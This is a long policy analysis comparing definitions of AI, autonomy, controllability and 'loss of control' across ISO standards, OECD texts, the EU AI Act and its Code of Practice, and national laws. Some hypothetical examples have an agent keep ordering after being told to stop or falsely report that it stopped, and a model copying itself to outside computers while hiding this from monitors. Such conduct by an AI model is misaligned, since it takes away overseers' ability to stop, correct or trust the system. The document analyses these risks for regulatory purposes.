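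The Omnibus also clarifies that codes of practice have less weight than harmonised standards. According to a recital, codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", the effect that Article 40 gives harmonised standards. Some members of Parliament had hoped that the G7's code would eventually grant this presumption. Providers of general-purpose AI models can still rely on an approved code to show that they meet their obligations. For now, the EU's most detailed wording on loss of control is in such a code.

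### Four meanings of autonomy

ISO also borrowed from the OECD. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the document behind ISO/IEC 22989, defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives", a phrase from the OECD's 2019 recommendation. A note to the definition adds that AI systems are designed to operate with "varying levels of automation". The OECD's sentence was the same, except that it ended in "autonomy". The change was almost certainly deliberate, since the ISO committee knew the OECD's work and compared the two bodies' accounts of an AI system's life cycle in an annex.

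Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is autonomous only if it can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without "external intervention, control or oversight". This is much rarer than working without human intervention under specified conditions, which the standard calls automation. The standard ranks systems from no automation to full automation and places autonomy above full automation. It defines an AI agent as an "automated" entity.

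OECD guidance defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can "learn or act without human involvement" after people have delegated a task to it. Recital 12 of the AI Act requires only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July, interpret the recital. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission reads autonomy as excluding only systems that work "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention". A system that needs a person to type in every input still has enough autonomy if it generates an output that nobody controls manually or specifies exactly.

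To see how far these texts differ, suppose an office manager tells an AI agent to keep the office supplied with paper and toner for less than €500 a month. The agent checks stock, compares suppliers and pays with a company card, without anyone approving individual orders. A simpler assistant recommends a supplier when the manager pastes in price quotes, but doesn't order anything.

| Text | Test for autonomy | Agent that buys supplies | Assistant that only recommends |
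|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Can change its own goal or intended use without outside control | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| OECD | How far it can act without human involvement | Highly autonomous | Slightly autonomous |
| Recital 12 | Some independence from people, and some ability to operate without them | Autonomous | Arguable |
| Commission guidelines | Generates an output that nobody manually controls or exactly specifies | Autonomous | Autonomous |

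Under ISO's definition, the agent that buys supplies is not autonomous because the manager sets its goal and it only chooses the means. It would count as autonomous if it decided that the office could save more on electricity and started negotiating with power companies. But the definition depends on what a system is *capable* of, and an agent built on a general-purpose model might be capable of this even if it never does it. Goals and means are also hard to separate. If the agent opens an account with a cheaper supplier, it has arguably given itself a new sub-goal, and the OECD acknowledges that some AI systems can do this.

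The recommending assistant does nothing until the manager supplies the quotes, so its developer could claim that it cannot operate "without human intervention", as Recital 12 puts it. The guidelines reject this argument, using the example of an expert system that follows "a delegation of process automation by humans". That phrase closely resembles the OECD's "delegation of autonomy and process automation by humans". The guidelines also cite the OECD's explanatory memorandum on another point, so the Commission appears to have used the OECD's own explanation to interpret its word "autonomy".

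In its guidelines, the Commission also cites ISO/IEC 22989 on "inference" and maintains that the Act's meaning of the term "does not contradict" the standard. It doesn't mention the standard's definition of autonomy, which would be much harder to reconcile with the Act.

A law that imposed duties on "autonomous AI" would cover few products now on sale under ISO's definition, but nearly all AI under the guidelines. A company that uses ISO's vocabulary in its technical documents could also confuse an authority that applies the Act's meaning, for example by truthfully describing its purchasing agent as "not autonomous". JTC 21 is preparing an overview report on key terms, which will refer to the Commission's guidelines where appropriate, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. The report might resolve some of this confusion, but it will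 contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

For a legislature concerned about loss of control, ISO's definition is arguably more useful, because a system that changes its own goals without oversight is close to what safety researchers fear. Like British military doctrine on autonomous weapons, it sets a bar that very few systems reach. A drafter would probably do better to describe this ability directly than to call it "autonomy", because EU law already uses that word for systems such as spam filters.

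The EU's 2023 regulation on machinery gives autonomy another meaning by defining autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless tractor, as having a mode in which "all the essential safety functions" work without an operator's permanent interaction. In *Autonomous systems*, the German research institute bidt objects that a machine would stop being autonomous if one of these functions failed, when it would make more sense to call it unsafe. The Digital Omnibus moves most AI requirements for machinery out of the AI Act and into this regulation, so engineers may have to work with both meanings.

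### What the guidelines exclude from AI

The Commission's test for autonomy excludes little, so its guidelines distinguish AI from other software by its capacity to infer. They count early medical expert systems like MYCIN as AI, which the US definition of 2020 does not.

The guidelines exclude chess programs that search possible moves and score positions with fixed rules. Deep Blue, which the OECD counts as AI, worked in broadly this way. The guidelines aren't entirely consistent, since they also list search methods among the techniques that make a system AI.

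The guidelines partly address Margaret Mitchell's objection that the definition covers ordinary weather forecasts. They exclude physics-based forecasts, even when machine learning speeds up the calculations, and a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. They also exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, two common statistical methods. The reasons can seem arbitrary. For instance, the guidelines treat many years of use as one sign that software is "basic data processing". This keeps familiar programs outside the law, even though old methods can still lead to wrong decisions about who gets a loan.

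The guidelines affect companies less than this suggests. The Commission expects the Act to impose no duties for the vast majority of AI systems, because most duties depend on how people use a system. The agent that buys toner would almost certainly be an AI system, but not a high-risk one.

### Whether these terms fit AI agents

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares how eleven laws, guidelines and policy papers describe AI agents, and finds no widely adopted legal definition of agentic AI. An ordinary language model produces an answer in one pass. An agent repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, and uses the result to choose the next action. Osmond and Jego argue that this difference is structural, so laws should identify agents by this cycle and their tools instead of by "levels of autonomy", which they think is the wrong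 idea.

The proposed test, which looks at whether a program runs in a cycle and which tools it can use, would separate an agent that buys supplies from an assistant that only recommends a supplier. ISO's definition and the Commission's guidelines both put the two in the same category. The test would also be easier to apply, because a regulator can inspect both features, whereas "independence" is open to argument.

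Even with this test, degrees of autonomy still matter. An agent that searches a library catalogue and one that controls a company's bank account may have the same structure, and most people would want stricter rules for the second. The number of steps an agent takes before anyone checks its work also matters. Osmond and Jego's proposed definition, which they drew from the documentation of six AI developers, refers to "minimal human intervention", so it reintroduces a scale. It also uses "autonomous" and "autonomously" without explaining them.

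Osmond and Jego's point about responsibility is stronger. In the Act, the provider develops an AI system and the deployer uses it. If a business takes a freely available model, runs it in an agent loop and gives it access to a live database, it has created most of the danger, even though another company made the model. The Act partly addresses this by giving the provider's duties to any business that substantially modifies a high-risk system. It is less clear what happens if the agent isn't high-risk at first but changes its behaviour once it gains new tools.

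They also dispute the idea of self-replication in the G7's code. They argue that a model can only write instructions for copying its files, which another program would have to carry out. This is technically correct, but an agent that buys toner also relies on other software to carry out its instructions, and the copying would be just as real as the purchase. The argument mainly shows that a safety test has to examine the whole system and its permissions.

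### Controllability

ISO comes closer to the vocabulary of AI safety in a technical specification of April 2024, a type of document with a lower status than a full international standard. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also known as ISO/IEC TS 8200, describes controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system functions. The controller can be an authorised person or another external agent, including a machine. A system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

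1. It can show its current state to the controller well enough for the controller to act.
2. It can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, which then change its state.

The agent that buys supplies would meet these conditions if the manager could see and cancel its pending orders. If it lost its connection and kept ordering toner, it would be in what the specification calls an "out of control state", in which a system cannot "listen for or execute feasible control instructions". The specification lists a lost connection as one cause of this state.

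The definition fits less well if the agent receives an order to stop but carries on because stopping would leave the office without toner. The definition uses the word "cannot", but this agent can execute the instruction and doesn't. A regulator could reply that a system that won't stop is, in practice, unable to. If the agent reported that it had stopped while it was still placing orders, it would more clearly fail the requirement to show its state. Safety researchers worry most about these kinds of behaviour, but the specification seems to be written mainly for ordinary engineering faults.

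The definition also has no minimum level of harm. A cheap device that loses its connection for a minute could count as out of control if its state is uncertain, because the specification treats uncertain states as unsafe. The specification defines a safe state as one that doesn't lead to "unwanted consequences or loss of control", but doesn't define loss of control.

ISO documents use "control" in several senses. The specification uses it for monitoring a system's output and correcting it. According to the specification, ISO/IEC 23894, the standard on AI risk management, uses the word for an organisation's ability to restrict activities that create risk. A company could therefore have all the controls that ISO/IEC 23894 recommends without anyone being able to stop its system.

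TS 8200 could nevertheless influence the AI Act. The specification calls controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight", which Article 14 requires for high-risk systems. Under that article, the people overseeing a system must be able, where appropriate, to use a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". TS 8200 defines "safe state", which the Act leaves undefined. Engineers used the phrase long before either text, so its appearance in both isn't evidence of copying. But the Commission has asked for a standard on human oversight. If JTC 21 used TS 8200's definitions in that standard, the definitions could gain legal effect without any change to the Act.

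### Who writes the standards and who can read them

Companies have good reasons to help write the standards they will later follow, and they can better afford to send staff to years of meetings. Critics worry that companies may define their own duties. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, was about the mix of experts in JTC 21 and the transparency of its work. The Commission answered the complainant's questions in writing in January 2025 and met two representatives a week later.

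Consumer and trade union groups also take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents European consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The European Trade Union Confederation attended JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. But neither organisation can vote on whether to adopt a standard, because only the national standards bodies have that vote. The Commission's review offers some protection, but it comes after the experts have made most of the choices.

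The public usually has to pay to read the finished standard. DIN, the German standards body, sells its version of EN 18286 from €149.80 (*Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). That is a small sum for a large company, but the cost adds up for a researcher or campaign group that may need dozens of standards.

On 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for free access to four such standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

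The Court didn't decide whether standards can be copyrighted, and the standards bodies emphasised this in their response. They maintain that copyright still applies and that sales help pay for writing standards. ISO and the IEC also sued the Commission in late 2024 over its decision to release standards that contain their material. The funding argument has some force, but it is weaker for a text like EN 18286, which JTC 21 wrote at the Commission's request to explain a law.

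Under the Court's reasoning, anyone should now be able to ask the Commission for EN 18286, because it has become a harmonised standard. The ruling doesn't extend so easily to ISO/IEC 22989 or TS 8200, which are not harmonised standards, even though JTC 21 may draw on them. ISO publishes the definitions in its standards free on its website, so a legislative drafter can copy ISO's one-sentence definition of autonomy. But ISO charges for the section of ISO/IEC 22989 that explains how autonomy differs from automation.

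## How national laws outside the EU borrowed AI definitions, 2023–2026

Drafters outside the EU have mostly used the OECD's definition of an AI system or the AI Act's adaptation of it, and have so far taken little from ISO's vocabulary. Certain phrases show which version they used. "Human-defined objectives" and "real or virtual environments" come from the OECD's 2019 text. The 2023 revision introduced "infers", "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical". A main clause that mentions autonomy suggests the AI Act as the source, because the OECD puts autonomy in a separate sentence.

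| Law or bill | Status | Objectives | System "infers" | Autonomy, adaptiveness | Closest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, Law 31814 (2023) | In force | human-defined | no | autonomy only | OECD 2019 |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 24-205 (2024) | Repealed before it took effect | explicit or implicit | yes | neither | OECD 2023 |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023, Senate version (2024) | Not enacted by 30 July 2026 | explicit or implicit | yes | autonomy only | OECD 2023 |
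| South Korea, Framework Act (2025) | In force since 22 January 2026 | "given objective" | yes | both | OECD 2019 and 2023, mixed |
| Japan, AI promotion act (2025) | In force | not mentioned | no | neither | none of these |
| Vietnam, AI law (2025) | In force since 1 March 2026 | explicit or implicit | yes | both | AI Act, with a definition from Korea |

### Colorado's definition and its repeal

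Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered any machine-based system that, "for any explicit or implicit objective", infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". This wording comes from the OECD's 2023 revision of its AI definition. In *AI Policy Defined* (2025), MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, traces Colorado's wording to the 2019 definition, which it finds "nearly verbatim" in most state bills. The statute's text shows that Cavello and colleagues are right to connect it to the 2023 revision instead.

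Colorado's drafters left out autonomy and adaptiveness and put the outputs in alphabetical order: content, decisions, predictions, recommendations. A Connecticut bill from earlier in 2024 had nearly the same clause, with the outputs in the same order, so the OECD's wording probably reached Colorado through Connecticut. Leaving out autonomy made the definition slightly broader than the AI Act's, but most of Colorado's duties applied only to "high-risk" systems that were a substantial factor in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The main exception was a duty to tell consumers they were interacting with an AI system, which applied to any system intended to interact with them. The act also exempted a long list of ordinary software, including calculators, spell-checkers and firewalls. According to MultiState, other states used this list as a template, and Connecticut's 2025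 bill copied most of it.

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a law replacing the state's 2024 AI act, a few weeks before that act was due to take effect. The old act will therefore never apply (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so the OECD's 2023 wording in it never imposed a duty on anyone in Colorado. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

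The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, avoids the term "artificial intelligence" (National Law Review, 2026). It instead regulates "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and computes an output "used to make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. Colorado thus moved from definitions based on the OECD's to those that began with the Algorithmic Accountability Act. It also followed Schuett's advice to keep "AI" out of the scope clause and define the risky application.

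A landlord's program might give applicants points for income and rental history, under rules that a person wrote, and rank them by their totals. It is doubtful that this program "infers" anything, and it probably isn't AI under recital 12 of the EU AI Act. Colorado's new law still covers it if the landlord uses the ranking to choose a tenant. The law doesn't cover an AI agent that breaks into a company's network, because no one is using the agent's output to decide anything about an individual. Colorado's repeal removed the earlier definition but left the list of exempt software almost intact.

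Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concerns about overregulation. It sees the same concerns in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and in the EU's May 2026 agreement to delay parts of the AI Act. The EU's agreement came too late to have prompted Colorado's repeal, although the Commission had proposed the delay six months earlier. Domestic pressure probably mattered more, since Colorado's legislators had been working on revisions from the time the governor signed the original act in 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

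### South Korea's hybrid and Vietnam's use of it

South Korea's definition combines the OECD's 2019 and 2023 versions. In the English translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an AI system works towards "a given objective" and affects "the real and virtual environment", as in the 2019 text. But it also "infers" its results and has levels of "adaptability", which the OECD added in 2023. The list of results omits "content", though "such as" keeps the list open and the act defines generative AI separately.

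The definition is also partly circular, since an AI system must be "AI-based". The act defines AI as "the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and understanding language. This brings back the comparison with human intelligence that the OECD had left out, and resembles part of the American list of 2018. It is very broad, because a tax calculator arguably implements a small piece of human reasoning.

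In *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, asks the National Assembly to narrow the act's definition of AI to systems that "create novel governance challenges". The complaint about breadth is fair, but officials would find "novel" harder to apply than the present wording. The breadth also does less harm than it seems to, because many of the act's duties concern "high-impact" AI in listed fields such as drinking water, medical devices and loan assessments. Companies still had reason to worry about the wording. Chiang and Chan, in *Lessons from South Korea as Taiwan prepares AI basic law*, report that disputes after the act passed centred on its definitions and on which businesses it regulates. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

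Vietnam's AI law, which its National Assembly passed in December 2025, appears to borrow from both Korea and the EU. It defines AI as the electronic performance of human intellectual abilities and lists the same five abilities as Korea's act in the same order, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Its definition of "AI system" follows the EU AI Act in referring to varying levels of autonomy, adaptation after deployment, and explicit or implicit objectives. Vietnamese lawyers had taken an interest in the Korean act, and the law journal Pháp luật và Phát triển published an account of its definitions. That account describes AI as the "recreation" of human intellectual capacities, while the Georgetown translation uses "electronic implementation". A court might think that a tax calculator implements a human ability without recreating one, so a legislature that worked from the Vietnamese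 wording could end up with a narrower law than one that used the Georgetown translation.

### Brazil, Peru and Japan

The AI definition in Brazil's bill has drawn on different sources over time. A commission of jurists wrote the first version in 2022, and the president of the Senate introduced it in May 2023. It described a system designed to infer how to achieve "a given set of objectives" through machine learning or through logic and knowledge representation, using data from machines or humans. All of this closely matches the Council of the EU's 2022 drafts, though the EU abandoned most of it in 2023. If the jurists copied the text, they must have used one of the earlier drafts, because they finished in the same month that the Council adopted its position.

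The Senate replaced this definition before it passed the bill in December 2024. Like the OECD's 2023 text, the new definition refers to explicit or implicit objectives and includes "content" in the list of outputs. It also says that outputs may influence a "virtual, physical or real" environment, which combines "real" from the OECD's earlier text with "physical" from the 2023 version. Brazil could update its wording easily because the bill was still pending. As of July 2026, the bill was still in committee.

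Peru's law of July 2023 copied the OECD's definition of an AI system four months before the OECD replaced it. The law describes a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, influences real or virtual environments, and operates with different levels of autonomy. Peru's drafters changed "machine-based" to "electronic-mechanical", which a literal reader might take to exclude pure software.

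Peru's law separately defines AI itself as an emerging general-purpose technology with the potential to improve people's well-being, support sustainable economic activity, increase innovation and productivity, and help with global challenges. The drafters took this wording almost word for word from the preamble of the OECD's recommendation, where it explains why AI matters to governments. The wording works badly as a definition because it fits electricity equally well. This is a clear example of the careless reuse that American legislative staff described to Cavello and colleagues.

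Japan's act of 2025 defines "AI-related technology" as technology that artificially substitutes for human abilities such as cognition, inference and judgement, together with systems that use it to process inputs and produce outputs. The wording resembles that of a 2016 Japanese law on the use of data, which defined the same term by artificial learning, inference and judgement. It follows neither the OECD's definition nor the EU's, although legislators must have known the international definitions, since Japan is a founding supporter of the OECD's AI principles and led the G7's work on its code. They could use a vague definition because the act mostly promotes research, asks companies to cooperate with the government and sets no fines.

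### A mapping of twenty jurisdictions

These six texts define AI in general. Safety researchers worry most about the danger from general-purpose models, which far fewer laws define. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the EU and nineteen countries that host no developer of frontier models, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the UK. They excluded the United States and China. By 30 July 2026 they had found 101 instruments that address general-purpose AI or its particular risks, including statutes, strategies and pending bills. An AI model helped find and code most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

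Forty-two of the 101 instruments define general-purpose AI or something close to it, such as generative AI. Only five of those 42 are binding: the EU AI Act, Korea's act and its enforcement decree, an Australian online safety standard, and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts. Such definitions therefore appear in five of the 20 binding instruments (25%) and 37 of the 81 non-binding ones (46%). Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions are most precise "exactly where precision carries the least consequence". Classifying instruments as binding or non-binding involves some judgement. Their text counts the Brazilian resolution as hard law, but their bibliography labels it soft law.

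This result fits Abbott and Snidal's view that precision and obligation can vary separately. A ministry can describe a language model in detail in its guidance because no company will argue over the wording to avoid a fine. But counting binding instruments understates the pressure that some guidance puts on companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates could lose its licence if it ignores its regulator's guidance on AI.

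To compare the definitions, Schwab and colleagues looked for six dimensions:

1. large scale, in parameters or in training computation
2. the ability to perform a variety of tasks
3. training on vast amounts of unlabelled data
4. use as a foundation for other AI systems
5. advanced capability compared with other models of the time
6. potentially high impact because of wide reach and risk

The EU's definitions together include all six dimensions, Australia's include five and Korea's four. Over two thirds of the 52 definitions omit the variety of tasks a model can perform, although this is what makes a model general-purpose. Eighteen include none of the six dimensions, because they define generative AI by what it produces, such as text or images. Such a definition covers a small program that only draws cartoons, but might not cover a highly capable model that controls laboratory robots and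 produces no text or images.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition, and fifteen of these rely only on a description of the technology or the content it produces. The other two, the EU and Korea, also use a capability threshold and let an authority designate models, probably because only they have binding, economy-wide duties for the companies that provide the most capable models. Elsewhere, the duties depend on a company's role or how it uses AI. For example, a central bank writing rules for its licensed banks doesn't need a threshold because it never has to decide which models are dangerous.

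In the EU, training a model with more than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest. In Korea, 10^26 operations is one of three conditions, and the model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, but it falls below Korea's threshold. Training it on 45 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and its status in Korea would then depend on the other two conditions.

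Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they built their framework partly from the AI Act, OECD definitions and the G7's work, so the EU's perfect score reflects where the six dimensions came from as well as how thorough the Act is. They tried to reduce this bias by counting definitions of narrower classes, such as generative AI, and by setting a lower bar for systemic risk than the EU does, but some bias remains. If a country defined the models it regulates by how long they can act without supervision, its definition could score zero on all six dimensions and still be better than the EU's at identifying the models most likely to escape human control. The study is therefore good evidence of how far other countries share the EU's vocabulary, but weaker evidence of how well they define the problem they are regulating.

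### How a word can move a duty

A model's parameters are fixed after training, and a system adds the software that people need to use the model. A legislature that confuses them may impose a duty on the wrong company. Of the 52 definitions, roughly half cover models and four cover systems in the AI Act's sense. Another eight use the word "system" but list properties of models, and eight more refer only to "AI" or "technology". According to Schwab and colleagues, only the EU distinguishes models from systems in binding law.

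For example, an American laboratory might train a language model, which a software company in Seoul turns into a program that scores job applications. A retailer then buys the program to screen applicants. A law that requires the developer of the "model" to test for bias puts that duty on the laboratory, while a law that refers to the "system" puts it on the software company. If the law refers only to "generative AI", each can argue that the other is responsible.

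Translation creates a further difficulty for the retailer. The AI Act treats the retailer as a deployer, a business that uses an AI system under its own authority, and requires it to assign people to oversee the program. Korea's act also divides AI businesses into two kinds. NYCU, a university in Taiwan, calls them developers and deployers in English and compares them with the EU's categories. But the Korean term for the second kind means a business that uses a developer's AI to offer a product or service, which describes the software company. The retailer only receives the product, so it is a "user" under the act, and the duties of AI businesses apparently do not apply to it. A compliance officer who relied on the English word "deployer" would expect the retailer to have duties in Korea that it has only in the EU.

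### Whether EU rules spread through the market

EU rules can spread without legislatures copying them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way strict EU product rules raise standards elsewhere. This usually happens through the market, because a company that must meet EU rules to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* explains the idea and questions how well it fits the AI Act. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, objects that people use the term loosely for several things, including EU laws that apply directly to foreign companies and changes that companies make without any legal duty.

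Before the EU had settled the Act's text, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that large US technology firms with high-risk systems would change their practices most. They also thought the EU could have influence by offering the first worked-out account of what trustworthy AI requires.

Foreign legislatures have copied less of the AI Act than the EU hoped. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, singled out Peru as a follower and found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Even Peru took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, a year before the EU adopted the Act. Chile's government based a bill closely on the Act, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted. Companies, academics and campaign groups all opposed the bill at hearings, and the government that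 took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Apart from Korea, the jurisdictions in the mapping that borrowed from the Act adopted its high-risk category, but none adopted its class of general-purpose AI models by name.

An expert reviewer told the researchers that Switzerland has so little AI law of its own because it relies on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. If so, the EU's market power gave Swiss legislators a reason not to copy the Act's wording, an effect that a search for copied laws would miss.

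The main objection to the market argument is that companies can divide AI compliance by country. As Schwab and colleagues recount it, the researcher Joel Christoph contrasts AI with data protection, where companies rebuilt their storage and consent systems to satisfy the EU and then had little reason to maintain weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere, give European customers a full risk assessment and give others only what their own law requires. Preparing two sets of documents costs little compared with training the model. Christoph (2026) writes in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that developers writing their first safety reports under the EU's code of practice can choose to prepare a package for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere could also use.

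M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Kenya, answers that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that companies that sign the code will in practice follow it worldwide because customising a model for each market would be expensive. CSET likewise expects that the code's safety chapter may shape what governments and companies elsewhere require of frontier developers. Christoph partly agrees, making an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, provided the EU specifies its requirements early enough to influence how developers build them.

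Which of them is right depends on the safety measure. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, that training changes the model's parameters, and a second version without it would cost money and attract few legitimate customers. Protection against theft is even harder to limit to one region, because a thief who copies the parameters in Texas can use them in Paris. But developers also rely on separate filters that block dangerous answers, and they could switch these off for customers in one country. They can easily limit incident reports to the EU's AI Office. A company can also avoid the expense by not selling in Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. Iradukunda's argument is therefore strong for training and security but weak for monitoring and reporting, and it applies only to companies that have signed the code and want European customers.

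Even when the market spreads a safety measure, it changes company practice and not other countries' statutes. A Californian laboratory that tests its models to European standards does not give a Brazilian judge a definition of systemic risk. But the laboratory's staff have to decide what the code's terms mean before they can run those tests. Drawing on Christoph's work, Schwab and colleagues warn that such interim interpretations develop into fixed systems that are expensive to unify later. If a legislature wants to define the same risks in a few years, companies may already have settled on their own working definitions.

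## Loss of control in the EU Code of Practice and in rival definitions, 2025–2026

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published on 10 July 2025, gives the companies that sign it a working definition of loss of control. No article of the AI Act defines the term. The Code is voluntary, but it attaches detailed duties to this risk. Other definitions from 2025 and 2026 use different thresholds, so the same event can be a loss of control under one text and a minor fault under another.

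The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It adds that this can result from causes such as deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking, resistance to having goals changed, or misalignment with what people want. The definition doesn't require any of these causes, so it also covers a model that nobody can stop because of an ordinary software fault.

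The word "or" leaves some doubt about whether all three abilities must be lost or only one. If someone has lost the ability to walk, talk or eat, most listeners will assume that all three are gone. On that reading, a model that ignores instructions but still has a working off switch is under control. It seems better to read the definition as met when any one ability is lost, since the Code's recitals call for interpretation in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk.

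### How the wording changed between drafts

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The first draft, of November 2024, called the risk "loss of control". The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) renamed it "loss of human oversight", but the third draft, of March 2025, returned to the older name.

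| Version | Name of the risk | What people lose | Consequences | AI that automates AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Loss of control | the ability "to control powerful autonomous" models | none stated | a separate risk |
| Second draft | Loss of human oversight | the ability "to oversee and control powerful autonomous" AI | may threaten public safety or lead to other systemic risks | an example of this risk |
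| Final Code | Loss of control | the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | none stated | a possible cause of this risk |

If the final text had kept the words "powerful autonomous", companies would have had to decide which meaning of "autonomous" applied, and under ISO's meaning hardly any model would have qualified. The final text avoids this problem by defining loss of control by what people can still do to the model. It also drops the reference to oversight. Some models may work too fast for anyone to follow but still stop when told to, and these fit the second draft's wording better than the final definition.

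The drafters also moved away from the term "dangerous capability". The first draft listed "dangerous model capabilities", including self-replication and long-horizon planning. In the second draft, the drafters called them "model capabilities" and explained that they "are not risks in themselves". The final Code lists them as possible sources of risk, including the capabilities to operate autonomously and to evade human oversight. A company has to consider them together with the model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) and with circumstances such as its access to tools. For example, a model that can plan for days is more worrying if it also tends to deceive its users and has access to a bank account.

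Soft law influenced the choice of risks. The second draft listed, as one consideration, whether major international texts sufficiently recognised a risk. Its examples were the G7's code, an OECD paper on future AI risks, and interim reports by a UN advisory body and by the experts behind the International AI Safety Report. The final Code cites "international approaches" and Recital 110, which had taken its phrase on control from the Bletchley Declaration. The Code's "misalignment with human intent" resembles that phrase. But neither the declaration nor the recital mentions directing, modifying or shutting down a model, so the Code's test for loss of control came from somewhere else.

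Loss of control stayed on the list of risks that every signatory must assess, but large-scale illegal discrimination, which the second draft had included, dropped off it. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), legislators who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which they said they had never intended. Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available AI models, considered cyber offence by far the most concrete of the third draft's four compulsory risks. The others were weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Hugging Face wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate concerns and warned that the list would shut out smaller developers and researchers.

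The final Code kept the same four systemic risks. Signatories must still consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they may conclude that a particular model poses no systemic risk to those rights, which they cannot do for loss of control. This is a little surprising, because EU courts have decades of experience with discrimination and none with loss of control.

### What a signatory must do

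A signatory first develops scenarios in which people might lose control of its model. It then gathers outside information, tests the model with at least state-of-the-art methods, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or just a label such as "moderate". Allowing a label helps because loss of control has so little history.

The company must also decide how much risk is acceptable. For some other systemic risks it may choose what kind of criteria to use, but for loss of control the Code requires measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's present abilities.

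Suppose a developer worries that its model could copy itself onto outside computers. A model in the lowest tier might be able to do this when testers give it the passwords. One in the second tier might find the passwords itself, and one in the third might also hide the copying from the people monitoring it. The developer must outline the safeguards each tier would require. If its most capable model has reached the second tier, the developer must also estimate when it will have one in the third. When it judges whether the risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin in case the tests understated the model's abilities.

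If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must, depending on the case, hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. This applies to development and internal use as well as to release, which matters for loss of control because a model could escape before any customer has used it. The Code's security rules also address this possibility by treating a model that copies its own parameters out of storage as an insider threat, in the same category as disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

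Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. After release, it normally has to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also report serious incidents. According to law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it has two days to do so if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

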